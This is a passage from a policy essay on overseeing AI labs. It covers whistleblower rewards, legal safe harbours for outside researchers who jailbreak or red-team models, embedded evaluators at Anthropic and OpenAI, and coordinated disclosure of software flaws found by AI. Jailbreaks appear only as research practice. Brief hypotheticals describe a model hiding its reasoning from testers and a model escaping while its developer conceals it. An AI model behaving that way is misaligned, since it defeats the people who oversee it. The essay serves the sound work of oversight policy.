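A tip's chance of earning an award cannot be calculated by dividing 47 by 24,980, which gives 1 in 530, because two people sent more than half of the tips in fiscal 2024, as the SEC reported, and many awards relate to tips from earlier years. The office received only 396 applications for awards that year. Whistleblowers still cannot count on an award. In one case in fiscal 2025, a whistleblower substantially advanced an investigation but received nothing because the SEC had not collected any of the penalty. The agency then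 denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people (Whistleblower Network News).

An authority also needs enough staff to read the reports it receives. Beri and Baker relay the criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. At the fiscal 2024 volume, each person would have roughly 500 to 830 tips to sort a year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but it might need a specialist to spend days on one set of logs. Without the staff for that, encouraging more reports may achieve little. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protection led to more reports of misbehaviour but not to the improvements in detection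 and deterrence that the paper's theory predicted.

### What a reward under SB 53 would be worth

SB 53 pays no reward to whistleblowers, and neither would S.1792. If California copied the SEC's percentages, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk when he left OpenAI, and a $300,000 reward would cover about 15% of such a loss. If California also copied the SEC's requirement that penalties exceed $1 million, a single violation would earn no reward.

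To replace $2 million in shares, a reward of 30% would require a penalty of about $6.7 million, and a reward of 10% would require $20 million. California could not close the gap by paying a larger percentage of the existing $1 million penalty. Beri and Baker point out that the reward has to be smaller than the penalty, since otherwise a company and a whistleblower could arrange a violation together and split the profit. Unless the penalties rise, protecting the shares themselves would do more for most AI researchers.

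The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati has worked out what the size of a reward should depend on. Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, looks for the smallest reward that deters companies from breaking the law. Two simplified conditions capture much of his reasoning:

1. An employee who cares only about money will report if *p* × *R* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the report succeeds, *R* is the reward and *C* is the personal cost of reporting.
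2. A company that cares only about money will obey the law if *q* × *S* > *G*, where *q* is the chance of punishment, *S* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the law.

If reporting would cost the engineer $2 million and has a 50% chance of success, the reward must be more than $4 million. Givati suggests that young employees at a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers about to retire, because they have more of a career to lose. He also finds that minor violations can call for larger rewards than serious ones. The law often sets a lower penalty for a minor violation, so deterring it requires a higher chance of punishment.

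SB 53's penalty may be too small for any reward to work. If a company expects to gain $50 million by releasing a model before its competitors, a $1 million fine will not deter it, even if someone is certain to report the violation. Bad publicity might deter it, but a reward would add to that only if it produced reports that nobody would otherwise make. Beri and Baker therefore recommend penalties large enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law, and a share for the whistleblower at least as large as the share the SEC pays.

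They also cite Givati's earlier article, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), for the claim that the best reward rises with the whistleblower's personal cost. But according to the article's abstract, the best reward rises over some ranges of cost and falls over others. So the high salary and valuable shares an AI researcher could lose do not automatically justify an equally high reward.

### False reports

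A large reward gives people a reason to invent violations. Still, Givati argues that the reward should be higher where false reports are more likely to succeed. If a company may be punished even when it obeys the law, it has less to gain from obeying. A larger reward encourages true reports more than false ones, which makes obeying worthwhile again. Beri and Baker conclude that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely lead to a penalty.

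False reports use up investigators' time. The SEC can permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, an economic analysis, notes that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American programmes. It recommends combining larger rewards with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports when the risk of retaliation is severe. Those penalties should apply only to people who lie, not to those who make honest mistakes.

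Protection can encourage false reports even without a reward. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier (2023) had students play managers who could embezzle money and employees who could report them. Afterwards, each manager could cooperate with the employee or take some of the employee's money. In some rounds the manager could not take money from anyone who had reported, and in some the manager learned about the report only at the end. The share of employees willing to report an innocent manager rose from 13% with neither protection to 54% with both, while embezzlement fell from 41% to 8%.

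The false reports in this game resemble a safety report that an engineer files to prevent a justified dismissal. But the game made lying unusually attractive, because a false report secured the employee's money and carried no penalty. The experiment gives good reason to keep the reasonable-belief requirement, which excludes deliberate lies, but it is weak evidence against protecting people who meet that requirement.

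### Money and moral motives

Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had moral motives, and financial motives appeared in only 27% of the cases. That low share is poor evidence that money doesn't matter, because only four of the thirty people used a legal process that could have paid them. Rewards might still discourage some reports, since someone who would have reported out of conscience may not want to look like a bounty hunter.

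Experiments give mixed results. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's paper as a literature review that supports rewards, but it mainly reports an experiment on protection and only briefly surveys earlier work. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), one of the studies in that survey, found that rewards made participants significantly more likely to report and did not substantially displace their other motives.

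*Reporting peers' wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2023), a field experiment also in Wallmeier's survey, found that rewards can instead reduce reporting. Fiorin asked employees in an education system to report absent colleagues. When reports could lead to penalties, offering a reward lowered the share of employees who reported a colleague from 15% to 10%. When Fiorin guaranteed that reports would have no consequences, the reward raised the share from 6% to 12%. The reward apparently deterred employees mainly when they would be paid for harming a colleague.

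An AI researcher might feel the same about reporting a teammate's mistake, but probably less strongly about reporting executives who had lied to the public. The SEC's procedure also separates the tip from the claim for money. A whistleblower has to apply for the award after the agency has won the case, and anyone who finds the payment distasteful can choose not to. Colleagues may still suspect that the whistleblower reported for the money, so a legislature should probably limit rewards to serious violations by companies.

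Rewards could also change how companies hire. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, warn that employers may choose people who seem unlikely to report over people who would do the job better. A laboratory might then avoid hiring the researchers who worry most about safety.

Large outside rewards may discourage employees from telling their company first. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a model in which most employees stop reporting internally once the reward passes a certain size, because they can't claim it if the company corrects the problem itself. The SEC tries to prevent this by giving whistleblowers credit for internal reports. In fiscal 2024 it awarded more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal complaints had led their employer to investigate and report itself.

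That solution works only if there is eventually a penalty. If the engineer warns the laboratory and it repairs the test environment the next day, there is no fine to share, but there may be a large one if the engineer waits until the model has escaped and the company has concealed the escape. The SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay in fiscal 2025, but even a reduced share of a large penalty is worth more than no award. A legislature that wanted early warnings could instead pay a fixed sum for a report that led a company to fix a serious danger. Someone would then have to decide whether the danger had been serious, which is much harder than calculating a percentage of a fine.

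## Protection for outside researchers who test AI systems

A university researcher who prompts a chatbot into giving dangerous answers does not work for the laboratory, so laws against retaliation by employers do not protect them. SB 53 protects covered employees, and S.1792 would restrain only whoever pays the person for work. The laboratory can still close the researcher's account, or sue them for breaking its terms of service, for hacking or for bypassing digital locks. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith research within stated limits will not lead to legal action or loss of access.

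### What an outside researcher risks

The most likely punishment for outside researchers is losing their accounts. Companies' usage policies forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards or make it produce hate speech, but safety tests often consist of trying to do these things. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers. In one case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. The company gave no warning, explanation or refunds, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

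A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same model. Longpre's talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* adds that some researchers fear hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers respond by choosing milder tests, such as text instead of images, or by sharing their results with only a few friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who went ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up before starting. It shows that companies have suspended researchers but not how often, and the paper calls OpenAI's enforcement "often lax".

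A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. It is unclear how the law applies to a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model ignores its safeguards. A paying customer who types a forbidden question has not broken into anything, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. But a researcher may not want to pay to test that argument in court. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss claims by *The New York Times*, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

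The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also carries criminal penalties, but in May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It defined this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote security or safety. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), prosecutors should also decline cases based only on someone exceeding the access a contract allows. This may help AI researchers more than the better-known protection for security research, because a biased answer is not a security flaw, and a company that objected to their work would accuse them of breaking its terms of service.

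The policy is an instruction to prosecutors, and the department can change it without Congress. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) reports lawyers' warnings that a defendant cannot rely on the policy in court and that it gives no protection against a civil suit. A laboratory could therefore sue a researcher whom the government had declined to prosecute.

Copyright law adds a further risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs, but the Office refused. According to Law360's *AI Researchers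 Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Office accepted that trustworthy AI mattered but thought legislators or another agency might be better suited to address it.

She reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", as quoted in Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. This is largely right about suspensions, since a company can close an account without a copyright claim. However, the refusal gave researchers no assurance against lawsuits under section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said that the Office was taking no position on the research itself. On the usual timetable, the next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

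### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in March 2024. They asked companies to make two voluntary commitments, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their research as authorised under the computer-misuse act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would say publicly that the work had been done in good faith. These promises could not stop a criminal prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is illegal in certain places, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments address this through guidelines or legislation.

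The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a researcher who embarrassed either company would have depended on that company to judge their motives favorably.

The technical safe harbour covers account suspensions. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, would not restrict a study because the results might hurt its interests, and would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. This requires a way to distinguish researchers from people who want dangerous answers, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two.

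One way is to let universities, public bodies or charities approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social-media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The paper suggests a pilot through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power and other resources. The other way is to review suspensions afterwards, through an appeal with published criteria and, ideally, an independent reviewer.

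Advance approval would suit a university team, which could start work knowing that nobody would cut it off halfway. A freelance artist with no institution to vouch for them would benefit less and would need the appeal. The paper also concedes that a company could undermine advance approval by accepting only a few partners. An appeal comes after the researcher has lost access, perhaps in the middle of an experiment that they cannot repeat because the company has since changed the model.

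Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. Only Google and Inflection gave users reasons for enforcement actions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeal process. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and some of them offered safe harbours, but these protections mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the boundaries remained vague. It did so before the paper was published, which suggests that companies can make such promises fairly easily.

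### What companies offered by 2026

Progress since then has been uneven. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues) found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

Laboratories have been more willing to pay for particular findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of questions about biological or similar weapons. Both companies selected the participants, and OpenAI required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. That October, Google launched a separate AI bounty that paid for attacks such as stealing a user's data through an AI product but excluded jailbreaks. A bounty protects people who test what the company has asked them to test. Someone who studies whether a chatbot encourages self-harm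 may find that no bounty covers the subject and that the ordinary terms of service forbid the test.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that authorises testing and gives researchers legal protection. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* presents it alongside an older statement for security research. According to CyberScoop, the new statement covers AI safety and unintended behaviour, and builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy. It therefore includes flaws that the department's definition left out because they are not security flaws. But it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it, and a promise about legal action does not by itself stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

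How well such promises protect researchers depends on their wording. GitHub, which hosts software projects, says it will take no civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules, and will give a researcher's name to a third party only with written permission. The rule on names is useful for AI research too, since a flaw in a chatbot may lie partly in the software of another company that has made the researcher no promise. IBM (2025) requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". If harm to IBM includes bad publicity, an honest report of a serious flaw could break the condition. A better rule would instead mention damage to the company's systems.

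### Good faith as a list of conditions

A company can observe what a researcher did much more easily than why. A safe harbour therefore works best if it defines good faith by conduct:

1. The researcher tests only systems that the rules allow, and limits any harm to users, the service and the public.
2. They do not deliberately look at other people's data. If they come across some, they stop, report it and delete their copies.
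3. They report the flaw promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period.
4. They do not demand money or favours in return for silence.

Suppose a sociologist sends a model 2,000 invented job applications, identical except for the applicants' names, and finds that it ranks some ethnic groups lower. She easily meets all four conditions. She has used no real person's data, and she could publish at once without helping an attacker. But neither a safe harbour limited to security nor the Justice Department's definition would cover her, and the Copyright Office refused an exemption for similar research. Because the rules grew out of computer security, they give the least dangerous of these tests some of the weakest protection.

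If a biologist tests whether a model will explain how to modify a dangerous virus, a successful test produces something harmful. The instructions would be stored in his account and on his laptop, where somebody could steal them. To limit the harm, he could ask questions that the safeguards should block but whose answers are already public. He should also stop once the safeguards have clearly failed, instead of collecting the complete recipe. Even so, a company watching its logs could not tell him from a terrorist, so it is reasonable to require approval before he starts. If he has to sign a confidentiality agreement to take part in a bounty program, the agreement should let him tell the public that the safeguards failed, without revealing how.

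The reporting condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose a student reports a jailbreak, hears nothing, and publishes after the agreed period, which Longpre and colleagues put at 90 days in most security policies. She should keep her protection if she told the company when she would publish and left out anything an attacker could copy. If she had to stay quiet until the company replied, it could suppress any report by ignoring it. Telling the company the publication date gives it time to repair the flaw and is not extortion, whereas demanding payment not to publish would be.

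### The objection that safe harbour shelters attackers

Laboratories have a serious objection to these protections. Researchers and attackers send the same prompts, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. If a company has promised not to suspend people who are doing research, an attacker may get several more days of access while the company checks that claim.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what the person did, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who sells the jailbreak or uses it to steal data has broken the conditions and can still expect to be sued. This seems to fully answer the objection to the promise not to sue. The threat of a lawsuit mostly deters careful academics, since few criminals hold back because of a company's terms of service.

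Judging researchers' conduct afterwards works less well for suspensions, because if the biologist was lying, he already has the instructions. Vetting would catch many impostors, and a university that is responsible for its access keys has a good reason to check who uses them. But vetters could still approve the wrong person, and strict checks would exclude honest researchers without the right connections. Checks should therefore be stricter for more dangerous research. The sociologist should need no permission, while someone who wants a model to help with viruses or cyberattacks should need it from a body that the laboratory does not control. The laboratory should still be able to suspend any account in an emergency, as long as it gives a reason and someone independent quickly reviews the decision.

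### Evaluators under contract

Some outsiders test models at the laboratory's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three kinds of work: testing models for dangerous abilities, reviewing the company's methods, and having specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. These evaluators have permission, so they don't have to fear a hacking claim for doing what the contract allows. They may see versions of a model that the public cannot, and in return the contract restricts what they can say.

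Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval if they ran the tests independently on the released version of a model. This helps, but outsiders can often repeat such tests themselves. The permission does not cover unreleased versions, which are where evaluators have special knowledge.

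A developer has good reason to read a report before publication, because it may contain a trade secret or a working attack, but the developer could also use the review to soften the conclusions. OpenAI told Reuters that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. That is a fair compromise when the redaction covers a line of code, but if it covers the test result itself, readers learn only that something is missing.

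The laboratory can also punish an unwelcome report without breaking any promise, by not hiring the evaluator again. An employee dismissed after a complaint might have a claim under a whistleblower statute, but an evaluation firm usually would not, and it could not easily prove why it was not rehired. Because evaluators have so few possible customers, losing one may take away a large part of their work. They can reduce this dependence by getting funding from other sources, but CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to pay for the work.

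### What embedded evaluators may report

Apollo Research, a nonprofit group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that even well-paid outsiders see too little if they test only the finished model. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use.

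In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". But two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports.

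Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The update says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but Accenture is an odd choice because it has other commercial ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter.

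OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November. Transluce, one of the four organisations involved, gives the clearest account in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine selected models, internal tests and records of earlier training runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

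| Evaluator | Laboratory | Work | Reporting terms or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Publishes its results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Embedded evaluation led by Faculty, its AI business | Access and reporting still unsettled in September 2026 |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Publishes on released models only; full findings go to a board committee |
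| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Publishes reports and may explain the limits of its work |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also publishes |

Some details of the OpenAI work come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

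Suppose Transluce finds that a model OpenAI uses only internally hides its reasoning from testers. Transluce can tell OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the complete findings, but its agreement with OpenAI forbids it to publish results about such models. For released models, Transluce controls the content of its report, though OpenAI may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may disclose what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and whether the refusal affected its conclusions.

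The route to the committee is valuable because directors would otherwise depend on what executives tell them. But it provides no one outside the company to receive the most worrying kind of finding, and Transluce's published terms do not mention regulators. An assessor could still rely on the federal trade-secret immunity, but only to report a suspected breach of law. Even if S.1792 passed, it would probably not restrain OpenAI, since OpenAI pays neither Transluce nor its staff. Refusing payment makes the evaluator more independent but may also remove its legal protection.

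Embedded evaluators are also a poor confidential channel for OpenAI's own staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so an engineer with a complaint would be identified to OpenAI. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but staff may still hesitate to talk. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

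Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say over much of the investigation, and Transluce says its own access is not employee-like. thezvi agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise but welcomes the assessments, since OpenAI arranged them voluntarily and chose credible partners. Both points are fair. The right to describe what OpenAI withheld is a real gain because a company that refuses a reasonable request must now expect readers to hear of it, though they still will not know what the withheld material contained.

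*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that others could copy. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company has overstated a model's safety, because customers keep relying on the claim in the meantime.

All these arrangements are voluntary, and a laboratory could decline to renew them, though this will become harder for the largest developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators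 adequate access, information and time. Under the Illinois law, companies will still choose and pay their auditors, but they will no longer be able to avoid an unwelcome audit by not commissioning one.

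## When a coordinator must be told of a flaw

A researcher with permission to test a model still has to decide whom to tell about the flaws they find. If they publish at once, attackers learn of a flaw on the same day as users. If they tell only the developer and promise to keep quiet, the developer has little reason to hurry. The standard compromise in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed delay.

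Reporting a flaw is mostly voluntary. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and developers deal with each other, knows of no rule that requires finders to report a flaw to the developer. However, since September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to alert a coordinator when attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products.

### The roles, and when to bring in a coordinator

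The finder discovers the flaw and usually writes the report. The developer checks the report and repairs the product. Deployers, the companies that run the product or build it into their own, install the repair or switch off the affected feature. The public needs to know enough to protect itself. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes a process in which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps asking what they should do about it and who else needs to know.

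A coordinator is a neutral body that passes the report between the finder and all the organisations that must act on it. Many flaws never need one, because the finder writes to the developer and the developer fixes the problem. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* and CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* suggest asking for help when:

1. The finder is new to disclosure, or has no time to see the case through.
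2. The developer does not answer.
3. The flaw affects several developers, or many companies downstream of one.
4. The finder and the developer disagree, for example about whether the flaw is real, how serious it is or when to publish.
5. The flaw could disrupt critical infrastructure, so its operators need to hear about it too.

Although active exploitation is not on this list, it changes the timetable because attackers already know about the flaw.

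CERT/CC may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. It cannot order a developer to fix anything, and its only real leverage is that it will eventually publish the flaw.

### How long a flaw stays secret

By default, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the developer, even if nobody has fixed it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC warns developers before publishing, and it posts their side of any disagreement. Its *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* recommends treating any deadline as the start of a negotiation.

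Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days and negotiates much less. Until 13 November 2026, under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a developer that released a fix in time got another 30 days before Project Zero published the details. Project Zero now publishes them on day 90 whether or not the flaw is fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). For now, this gives fast developers more time between fix and publication. Project Zero used to publish on day 77 if the fix came on day 47, and on day 113 if it came on day 83, but in both cases it now publishes on day 90. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, when Project Zero will be stricter than CERT/CC.

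CERT/CC argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit "won't realistically help". Project Zero argues that language models make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, and that they help people turn a published fix into a working attack. These arguments are compatible. If a flaw stays secret for only two weeks, a 45-day limit leaves a month in which attackers know about it and users don't, however hard the developer is working.

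Some evidence suggests that flaws now stay secret for less time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes three cases collected by the security researcher Himanshu Anand. In the first, he was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw in an online shop. In the second, he used a language model to build an attack from a published fix in half an hour. In the third, another researcher agreed to five days of secrecy with Linux distributors, but outsiders who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. These cases show that a long embargo can fail completely, but not how common rediscovery is, because Anand chose them to make a point.

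Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. Developers warned Project Zero that a sudden change could expose unfixed flaws, make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or lead some of them to stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up".

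### When a laboratory's model is the finder

AI laboratories now find so many flaws in other people's software that the volume tests all these arrangements. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models produced 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. That share will probably rise, since some reports are recent, and some of the 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check may be false alarms. Still, people are fixing flaws far more slowly than models find them. Partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its strongest model for cybersecurity, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according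 to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for handling such findings. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. The company reports privately and usually publishes only with the developer's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the developer is unlikely to act. In those cases it may also tell national response teams or CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

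Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day limit for flaws that Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws reported from that date, the limit is 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator.

| Finder or coordinator | Limit for an unfixed flaw | If attackers are already using it | After a fix |
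|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | Usually sooner | No set delay |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 | A separate Google policy, which set 7 days under the old rules | No extra delay |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days, with a possible 14-day extension | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
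| OpenAI | None | May publish without consent | Usually publishes only with consent |

OpenAI's flexibility suits a volunteer with a day job, but its exceptions are so broad that a maintainer can't tell when, or whether, OpenAI will publish. Anthropic sets dates that are easier to plan around, and promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company was also giving maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws that had already passed the old 90-day limit. If many maintainers can't meet a 90-day limit, a 30-day limit will mostly lead to more flaws becoming public before they are fixed, unless the suggested repairs that Anthropic tries to send with its reports save maintainers a lot of work.

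A finder can also reveal a little before the deadline. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the text that discloses nothing about it. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed them. Outsiders see only the hash and a date until Anthropic has notified the maintainer. They then learn how serious the flaw is, but they learn the project's name only after the deadline has passed. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would reveal more, naming the developer and the product within about a week of its report but withholding the technical details. Naming the product is more useful to deployers because they can prepare for the fix, but it also helps attackers decide where to look.

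Until Anthropic revised its terms, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings confidential. They may now share them with other security teams, maintainers, regulators and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Under the old terms, a bank that found a flaw in software that other banks also used could not have warned them.

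### The European duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this reporting compulsory. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies previously shared such information mostly by choice. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act's other rules take effect.

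A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must take three steps, which European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a full notification.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report.

The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the report goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national response team designated as coordinator in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. The duty also covers products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). Severe security incidents have a similar procedure.

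Manufacturers do not have to tell a coordinator about flaws they repair before anyone exploits them, according to TechTarget. The duty binds only manufacturers, so a university that discovers a flaw does not have to report it.

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes as a broad category of hardware and software that connects to a device or network. A coding agent or desktop assistant that customers install should therefore qualify. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to work, so the duty may extend to the model behind an installed assistant even though it runs on the company's servers. A chatbot that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act, which regulates products rather than online services. Whether the duty applies to a model could therefore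 depend on whether customers use it through an app or a browser.

### Why AI flaws fit this system badly

Coordinated disclosure developed to handle mistakes in one company's code that an attacker can exploit and the company can fix, but many AI flaws are different.

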